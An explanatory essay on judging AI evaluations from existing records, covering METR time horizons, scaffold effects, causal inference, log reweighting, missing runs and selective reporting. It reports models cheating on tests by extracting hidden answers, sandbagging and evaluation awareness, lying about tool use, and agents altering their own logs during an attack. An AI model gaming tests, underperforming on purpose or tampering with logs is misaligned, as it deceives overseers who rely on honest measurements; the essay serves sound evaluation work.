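# Evaluating AI systems without operating them: what a review of existing evidence can establish

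## Running an evaluation and reviewing one

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which somebody gives the system an input, lets it produce an output or take actions, and applies a grading rule to the result. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run such tests to learn whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Regulators and outside researchers also have a stake in the results, but few of them can repeat the tests. Most judge the system from evidence provided by people who ran it, such as published scores, internal reports, logs of single tests, and answers from the developer's staff.

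Operating a system means giving it inputs and letting it produce outputs or take actions, whether in a test or in ordinary use. An evaluation run is a test in which someone operates the system on chosen tasks, recording and scoring what it does. A read-only review is an assessment of a system based on existing records, documents and answers, without operating it. The developer builds the system, the evaluator runs tests on it, and the reviewer judges evidence that others produced. One organization often holds several of these roles.

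### From a task to a published score

The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff arrive at one such figure.

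METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To use a computer, it needs a scaffold (often called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

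Before the runs that count, METR does some elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. Its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and repair failures unrelated to ability. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger set, limiting the time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each run. In theory, the thousand or so runs take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

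Each run produces a transcript of the inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the developer shares it, the chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, a booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A reviewer who receives only transcripts may be unable to check the database.

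Grading follows. METR's staff look for reward hacks, runs in which the system earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the test, using language models, keyword searches and their own reading. Several people check the flagged runs and settle the scores. Last, METR fits a curve. If a task takes a human expert time *t*, the predicted chance that the system succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where METR picks *h* and *β* so that the curve matches the observed successes and failures as well as it can. The value of *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. That single number is what most readers ever see.

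### What the number depends on

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the process of producing a score into setting up the test and accessing the model. Choices at every stage can change the score, and several people have measured by how much.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a system carries out through a computer's command line, and found defects in 28 of them. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, while the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). A reviewer who had only the old scores would have ranked the agents about right but underestimated what some of them could do. Server configuration can also shift coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure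 noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

Scaffolds can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a system has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Within the Standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort setting from "low" to "max" raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize publishes both harness results because the first allows models to be compared through one minimal interface, and the second shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

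Grading can also change the score, even when the runs are identical. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

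A score depends on how evaluators operated the system and graded its output. This matters most for upper-bound claims, such as "the system cannot do this" or "it does this no more often than a stated rate", because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. It may also reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation environment.

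### Two senses of "without operating"

Whether evaluation can do without operation depends on whose operation one means. Roles come apart easily. The list of past work in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with no company involvement, so there the evaluator was independent of the developer. A reviewer can stand apart from both and never touch the model. (An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, can take either role.)

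Evidence about an AI system's behaviour, however, exists only if somebody has run the system, in a test or in use.

A developer can report how it built a model without anyone running it, but inferring the model's abilities from those facts can still depend on people having run earlier models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. The estimate helps rule out a dramatic jump in ability without anyone running Opus 4, but only because people had run the earlier models and knew what those could do.

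In practice, one assessment often involves both running tests and reviewing existing evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with direct access from OpenAI, but its own measurement was too fragile to rely on. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR likewise combined its own results with a reading of the model's reasoning and with OpenAI's assertions about training and expected capabilities.

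### The range of review work

The review that takes the least work is reading what is already public. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had also printed. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That gap is still enormous, and finding it required only published results and their test conditions.

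A reviewer with more access reads non-public documents and questions staff. For its 2025 review, METR received Anthropic's unredacted risk report, an internal critique of that report and sample data from earlier alignment assessments (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). It also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions behind the reviewer's conclusion for the developer to confirm or deny, and followed up in writing and in interviews. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its impression of the models' capabilities also drew on time horizons it had measured before, so even this review relied partly on the reviewer's own runs.

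Raw transcripts show a model's behaviour more directly than a summary, which can leave out the reason for a failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two of the company's staff read through low-scoring attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model seemed to start each move from scratch. They traced this to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Reading the transcripts gave them a likely cause, but to test it they had to operate the model again, with its reasoning retained and old messages condensed. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

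Re-analysis means rescoring existing raw outputs or redoing calculations from them, without new runs. In March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty term from the calculation that fits its success curves. The correction, which required no new runs, lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Re-running means operating the system again to see whether a reported result recurs. Epoch AI does this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI ran the questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but it cannot identify the cause because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and other details. Such a gap seems to be unusual, since Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA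 scores for models released from 2023 to 2025 were close to what it measured.

A read-only review can include re-analyzing existing results but not re-running the system under review. A reviewer who uses a language model to sort ten thousand transcripts is operating an AI system, but the review is still read-only as long as that model is not the system under review. If the reviewer asks the developer to run one more test, the reviewer operates nothing, but the result comes from a new run that the developer controls.

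### How others divide the field

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, have each published a classification of outside assessments. Neither sorts them by whether the assessor operates the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of assessment. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions: confirmation of the developer's work, robustness (checking a safety claim by different methods) and supplementation (lending expertise or capacity). Confirmation can involve either reviewing existing evidence or running the model.

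| Type of assessment | Who uses the term | What the assessor does | Operates the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | OpenAI | Applies its own tests | Yes |
| Subject-matter expert probing | OpenAI | Tries realistic expert tasks and rates the help received | Yes |
| Methodology review | OpenAI; Frontier Model Forum, under confirmation | Judges how the developer designed, ran and interpreted its tests | No |
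| Replication testing | Frontier Model Forum, under confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests | Yes |
| Holistic review | Frontier Model Forum, under confirmation | Checks the reasoning from results to safety conclusion | No |
| Open-ended assessment and adversarial testing | Frontier Model Forum, under robustness | Applies its own methods, or attacks the safeguards | Yes |
| Supplementation | Frontier Model Forum | Designs or helps to carry out tests for the developer | Depends on the job |

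OpenAI recommends methodology review where outsiders lack the means to repeat an experiment, as with its costly worst-case tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a methodology review cannot catch implementation mistakes that surface only when someone runs the test. It also notes that a holistic review relies on documents, which describe intended designs and may not match what the developer actually runs. These gaps should lower the assurance level, which is the stated degree of confidence in a reviewer's conclusion, given the access and work behind it.

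METR draws a different distinction, between criticising a developer's case and building one's own case for risk or safety. It calls the latter a "holistic assessment", which is easily confused with the Forum's "holistic review", an examination of the developer's case. The 2025 sabotage review was a criticism of the developer's case. Anthropic chose the claims and set out the evidence, and METR said where it disagreed. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment.

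An assessor can build its own argument largely from the developer's answers, so an independent case doesn't necessarily rest on independent testing. The pilot for the Frontier Risk Report included a questionnaire for developers, and METR used it again, with updated answers from OpenAI, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

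## Which claims can be settled from records

METR based its view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art partly on figures that other people had produced. How far a reviewer can rely on such records depends on the claim. A reviewer can establish from a single transcript that a model wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), but may not be able to establish that the model cannot write one, even from a million transcripts of failed attempts.

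The table sorts the claims a reviewer meets into seven kinds. It assumes that the records are genuine and complete.

| Claim | What records can show | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The behaviour occurred, or the ability is at least this great | One authentic transcript, with evidence of the outcome, is enough | Nothing, for the conditions of that run |
| 2. The evaluator ran the test as described | Whether settings, code, prompts and logs match the description | Nothing |
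| 3. The evaluator computed the score correctly | Whether the same calculation on the raw outputs gives the same score | Nothing, once the grading rule is fixed |
| 4. The behaviour has this frequency in the recorded runs | A count | Accurate labels for each run |
| 5. The system cannot do it | How often it failed, and how hard the evaluators tried | Good reason to think the elicitation was adequate |
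| 6. It would not do it under other conditions | Rates under the recorded conditions, and estimates for a new mix of them | Overlap between old and new conditions, and stable behaviour within each |
| 7. A given part of training caused it | Whether that part took place, and when the behaviour first appeared | A comparison of models trained with and without it |

### Claims about what happened

The first four claims are about past events, so good records can settle them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a system's completion of a task as conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much.

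The reviewer still has to work out which ability a success demonstrates. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by extracting hidden source code, the transcript proved that it could find and read the code, but not that it could solve the task. On a multiple-choice test, one right answer may be a lucky guess. A lower bound also holds only for the kind of task in the record. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar result on other questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it.

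A reviewer can settle whether the evaluator ran the test as described by comparing the description with the settings and logs. The confusion over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was of this kind, and the published test conditions were enough to resolve it.

Records can also reveal mistakes in a calculation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They found errors in two of the forecasts they compared their method with, and neither correction required running a model. The first forecast assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. During the analysis, the researchers noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3,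 so the error had made this forecast look much less accurate than it was. Correcting the error in the second forecast reduced the number of categories in which their method did better from eight of nine to six.

A reviewer can confirm from the record that a system answered 60 out of 100 cybersecurity questions correctly and still reject the inference that it is competent at cybersecurity. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of ability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

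Frequencies in the recorded runs need a little more care because a person or a model has to label each run. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, and they describe their rates as the outputs of a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. Changing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, according to research cited in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). The rates also depend on which runs are included. OpenAI's study left out temporary chats, business customers, API use, and any conversation with a file attached. Its rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT traffic, and a reviewer who quotes them for ChatGPT as a whole is making a different claim.

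### Why failures prove less than successes

Let p(e) be the chance that a system succeeds at a task under elicitation method e, counting the choice of scaffold as part of the method. What people usually mean by the system's ability is the highest chance that any method can reach:

ability = max over all e of p(e)

One success under one method shows that p(e) is above zero for that method, so the maximum across methods is also above zero. A thousand failures under the same method can put a tight upper limit on p(e) for that method, but they don't limit p(e) for other methods, and the maximum may come from one that nobody tried.

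Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows (a common class of memory bug). When a project called Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A reviewer could have found every figure in the first set of records correct and still have been badly wrong to conclude that the model could not exploit most of these flaws.

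The claim therefore depends on whether the elicitation was adequate, which in turn depends on whom the claim is meant to cover. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle set an upper bound on what attackers can get from a model. Evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of it. They may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or the chance to train the model specifically for the dangerous task. If they fail even so, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too, provided that nobody steals the model and that the evaluators thought of the routes an attacker would take. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet these conditions.

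There is no such yardstick for a system that acts on its own. It might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out, or deliberately underperform on the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. That seems right for the claim that no method would get the system to do something, but it is too strong for the claim that an amateur with public access would not, and their own discussion of misuse allows for this weaker claim.

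Records can help a reviewer judge how well evaluators elicited a model's capabilities. They may show how many scaffolds the evaluators tried, whether they trained the model on the task, and whether runs failed because a tool broke. They may also show whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score more than tripled with reasoning effort alone, so someone who had seen only the lowest setting would have had no basis for an upper bound. Evidence like this can fairly quickly discredit a claim that a model cannot do a task. Such a claim is, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* puts it, "only as good as the effort spent asking", so supporting one takes much longer.

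### Observing and intervening

Even a perfect record of how the system behaved under past conditions may not settle whether it would misbehave under different ones.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges questions about cause and effect on three levels:

- **Seeing**, written P(y | x): how likely is y among the cases where x happened to be present?
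- **Doing**, written P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if somebody sets x?
- **Imagining**, written P(y_x | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened under x instead?

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from its sales data alone, because past price rises may have happened in different circumstances. More data of the same kind would not help. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved more generally that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions (a result restated in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026).

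A treatment can have the higher success rate overall and still have the lower rate in every subgroup of patients. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) retell a medical example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, but surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover anyway.

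If stone size (z) is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment (x) and the outcome (y), a formula that Pearl gives turns the observations into the effect of an intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Small stones made up 51% of cases. Weighting each treatment's results by that share gives 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for the other procedure, which reverses the ranking. This adjustment relies on the assumption that z is the only common cause, which Pearl notes data of this kind can neither confirm nor refute.

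The same problem could arise with AI records. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3% of runs with a safety monitor on and 1% of runs without it. If engineers switched the monitor on for the riskier tasks, this difference would not be a reason to remove it. A reviewer who didn't know how the engineers chose could not tell from the logs how the monitor affects misbehavior.

Random assignment solves the problem because whether the monitor is on no longer depends on how risky a task is. The reviewer does not have to run the experiment; if the developer switched the monitor on at random and kept the logs, a reviewer can estimate the monitor's effect from them. A read-only review can therefore go beyond Pearl's first level, association, but only for interventions that other people have already made.

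### Reweighting a log

Reviewers often face a milder version of the problem, where the developer has logs from one mix of requests and the reviewer wants the failure rate for another. The inverse-propensity estimator is the standard statistical tool for this.

In its usual form, the estimator answers a question about policies, meaning rules for choosing an action in a given situation. An old policy produced the logs, and somebody wants to know how a new one would have done. For n records, with situation xᵢ, action aᵢ and result rᵢ, the estimate is

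V = (1/n) · Σᵢ rᵢ · π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where π(a | x) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation x. An action that the new policy would choose five times as often counts five times as much. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the version for a new policy that always picks the same action in a given situation, and they credit the idea to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

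The estimate is right on average only under a condition called overlap or common support. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) writes it as

π_new(a | x) > 0 implies π_old(a | x) > 0

In words, the old policy must have had some chance of doing anything that the new policy might do.

Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the advertising system for Microsoft's Bing, give a more general form. Each record's weight is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones, so any factor that stays the same cancels out. In request logs, a record's probability is the chance of getting that type of request multiplied by the chance of failure given the type. If the failure rate for each type does not change, the weight is the type's new share of requests divided by its old share.

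A reviewer might have a log of 100,000 requests, 98% of them type A and 2% type B. Type A requests fail 0.1% of the time, and type B requests fail 5% of the time. The reviewer wants the failure rate for a customer who sends equal numbers of each.

| Type | Logged requests | Logged failures | Weight for an even mix | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98,000 | 98 | 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51 | 50 |
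| B | 2,000 | 100 | 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 | 2,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 198 | | 2,550 |

We can tell without running the system again that the logged rate is 0.198% and the rate for the even mix is 2.55%, nearly thirteen times as high.

Almost all of the new figure comes from the 2,000 requests of type B, so it is less precise than one might expect from a log this size. With a log of only 1,000 requests, the reviewer would expect 20 of type B and one failure among them. One failure more or less would then move the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. Dudík and colleagues identify the method's main weakness as its variance, which grows as the old probabilities get smaller.

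Now suppose the customer will also send a type C, which never appears in the log, making the new mix 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. The weight for C would be 0.20 divided by zero, but there are no records to apply it to. A program that adds up the weighted failures would skip C without raising an error and return 2.04%. That is lower than the rate for the even mix, but only because the missing type has contributed no failures. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the log contains only actions that the new policy would never take and the estimate is exactly zero, with zero variance. A careless reader could mistake this for a very precise measurement of a flawless system.

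No reweighting gives a rate for C, but the log does support a range for the overall rate. C's failure rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate must be between 2.04% and 22.04%, before any allowance for sampling error. Bottou and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and use them to distinguish two sorts of uncertainty. Collecting more of the same data will narrow the range if it is wide because the log is small, but if the log never covered the relevant conditions, somebody has to collect different data. Reviewers can use this distinction when deciding what to request from a developer.

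One way to get a single number anyway is to leave out type C, but according to *DOLCE* (2025), such remedies typically change the population that the estimate describes. Another is to fit a statistical model to the outcomes for A and B and use it to predict those for C, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method. In their tests on nine classification datasets, it had a much larger bias than reweighting. They recommend combining the two methods in the doubly robust estimator, which corrects the model's prediction with weighted data. Type C has no data for this correction, so only the prediction remains.

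Where overlap holds, reweighting can work very well. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the thresholds that ads had to clear to appear above Bing's search results, and logged 22 million result pages over five weeks. From these logs they calculated the effect of lowering the thresholds by about 18%. The result closely matched measurements from a separate share of traffic that ran with the lower thresholds. But this overlap existed because the engineers had randomised the thresholds. Ordinary chat logs aren't designed this way, and they cover whatever users happened to ask.

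### When behaviour within a type changes

The 2.55% figure also depends on the assumption that type A will keep failing at 0.1% and type B at 5%, whatever the mix. Logs can't guarantee this, and with AI systems the assumption can fail in several ways.

The types may be too coarse. If type B is "coding requests" and the new customer asks for harder code, 5% is the wrong rate for that customer, for the same reason that the overall success rates misled in the kidney stone study. Earlier requests may also affect later ones, through a model's memory, files that several agents share, or users who learn what works. Bottou and colleagues use the term "isolation assumption" for the assumption that one trial does not affect another, and they advise constant scrutiny of it. If the log comes from tests, evaluation awareness can make a model respond differently to the same request in use.

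The system itself may change when developers update its standing instructions, replace a tool or release a new model. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, although Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the instructions make this comparison harder to interpret.

Their study is also an unusually direct test of how well old records predict a new model's behaviour. It compares the team's own method, deployment simulation, with a simple forecast from records alone, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Deployment simulation requires operating the new model. It takes real conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply and counts the misbehaviour.

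The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the old records did for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better than theirs. Eleven kinds changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. Running the model helped with lying about the use of tools, where the old rate was 65.0 per 100,000 replies, the simulation forecast 198.2, and the actual rate was 206.8. The old records were closer for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The old rate was 11.0, the simulation forecast 1.7, and the actual rate was 35.2.

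The old records were a decent guide while little changed, but a reviewer who has only those records can't tell in advance which rates are about to change. Running the new model also produced errors. The team traced most of the largest ones to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, and estimated that with a perfect match the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The source of the conversations mattered less, but the average error still rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the team replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

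*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives a formal method for deciding whether findings from one setting carry over to another. The analyst draws a diagram of the causes and marks where the two settings may differ. A procedure then determines, before anyone looks at data, whether the transfer is possible and which measurements it needs. For a language model, drawing the diagram is probably the hard part, since few people could say with confidence which features of a prompt or scaffold the model's behaviour depends on. Even so, requiring a developer to write down what is supposed to stay the same gives the reviewer a specific claim to check.

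### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Suppose a model lies about using its tools, and the developer blames one stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from rewards. Training records can show that the stage took place and that its reward rule gave credit for such lies. If the developer kept checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), testing them may show that the lying was rare before the stage and common after it. That would make the explanation plausible but wouldn't establish it, because the data, the length of training and the type of task may all have changed at the same time.

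Records are better for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. If a checkpoint from before a training stage already output the same lies, that stage did not introduce them, though it may have made them more common.

Comparing the developer's released models gives even weaker evidence, since one model usually differs from the next in many respects at once. Testing the claim requires an experiment in which the developer trains two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the suspect reward rule and one without, and tests both. As with the safety monitor, a reviewer can find the answer in the records only if the developer has already run this experiment.

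Pearl's second level includes questions such as whether a reward rule makes models lie more. His third level includes whether the rule caused the lie in a particular transcript, and Pearl holds that controlled experiments alone cannot answer questions of that kind. Doctors cannot give a patient a drug and also observe how the same patient would have done without it. AI developers have an advantage here because they can copy a checkpoint and train it with and without the reward rule. But chance affects both training and each reply, so a single pair of copies may differ for reasons unrelated to the rule.

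A reviewer also has to check what the developer varied. OpenAI's staff changed two scaffold settings together when they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, so the overall gain measures only the settings' joint effect. Similarly, if a developer removes a reward rule and a batch of training data together and the model stops lying, the records support attributing the change to the two removals together, but not to either one alone.

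## Checking that the records are complete and genuine

A reviewer can count the failures in a set of transcripts correctly and still get the wrong rate if runs are missing or have been changed. Runs can go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a server crash or a batch launched with the wrong prompt. But a developer that wants a good result also has a reason to leave out the bad runs, and the files the reviewer receives may look the same either way.

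### Accounting for every run

Before opening any files, the reviewer should work out from the evaluation plan how many runs ought to exist. A plan with 100 tasks and six attempts at each, for one model under one setting, should produce 600 transcripts. Comparing this number with records that the developer keeps for other purposes, such as the list of launched jobs or the bill for computing time, can help because someone who drops a run from the results folder may not think to remove it from those records.

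Suppose the developer supplies transcripts of 571 out of 600 runs, and the system did something dangerous in 30 of the 571, or 5.3%. The rate over all 600 runs could be anything from 5.0%, if none of the 29 missing runs was dangerous, to 9.8%, if all of them were. The gap doesn't matter much if the developer's argument depends only on the rate being below 10%, but if it depends on a rate below 6%, the reviewer can't accept it until somebody accounts for the 29 runs.

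For each discarded, failed or repeated run, the reviewer should next ask why staff set it aside and whether they had already seen its score. A run that ended because the network went down provides little evidence about the model, but discarding every crashed run may also remove those that crashed because the model tampered with its environment. Repeating runs can distort a score even if nobody means to cheat. If a model succeeds half the time, and staff rerun only the failures, once each, and keep the new results, they will record a success rate of about 75%.

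The reviewer then has to identify the exact model, not just the product name, and its settings, including the scaffold, the standing instructions, the reasoning effort and the token limit. In April 2025, Meta had an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. The operator then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

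Last, the reviewer should trace who or what wrote each record. A transcript may come from the scaffold, a cloud company's server or the agent itself, and an agent that can write to its log folder can also edit its logs. This is a practical concern, because transcripts from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face were altered.

### The best of ten attempts

Selective reporting can mislead even when every record is genuine. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. Its true accuracy is 50%, but its score varies between attempts with a standard error of

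√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If the developer makes ten attempts and reports only the best, the score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, because that is where the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution tends to fall:

50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%

A single attempt has about a 7% chance of scoring 58% or more, but with ten attempts there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of attempts and for a longer test.

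| Attempts | Expected best score, 100 questions | Expected best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% |

These figures treat every question as a coin toss. Real models answer some questions more reliably than others, so their scores usually vary less across repeated attempts at the same questions. If a model had a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, its accuracy would still be 50%, but the standard error would be 3 points and the best of ten attempts would be near 54.6%. A reviewer who has the model's answers to each question from several attempts can estimate how much the score varies.

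Selective reporting can also make a score look lower. A developer who wants to show that a model is bad at designing pathogens could report the worst of ten attempts, which in the coin-toss case is near 42.3%. For an upper-bound claim, the concern is scores that are too low. The ten attempts needn't all use the same procedure, since a developer can just as easily choose among ten prompts or ten ways of scoring.

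A reviewer who has all ten results can average them, which cuts the standard error to about 1.6 points. A reviewer who has only the best result and the number of attempts can still make a rough correction. If the developer won't say how many attempts there were, the reviewer can't correct the score.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating skill from contests between pairs. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

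P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how well each model does.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that private testing breaks this assumption. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In their sample from the site in early 2025, they found 27 private models that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These models appeared under anonymous labels when users voted on them. A company could then release the variant that had done best while the other scores stayed unpublished.

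Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit in two ways. First, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their list of findings but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, and these can't both be right. Second, they ran an experiment on the real leaderboard with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

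Singh and colleagues also found that the operator had quietly retired 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, and they showed that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that a gain on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, doesn't establish a gain on the leaderboard.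 LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

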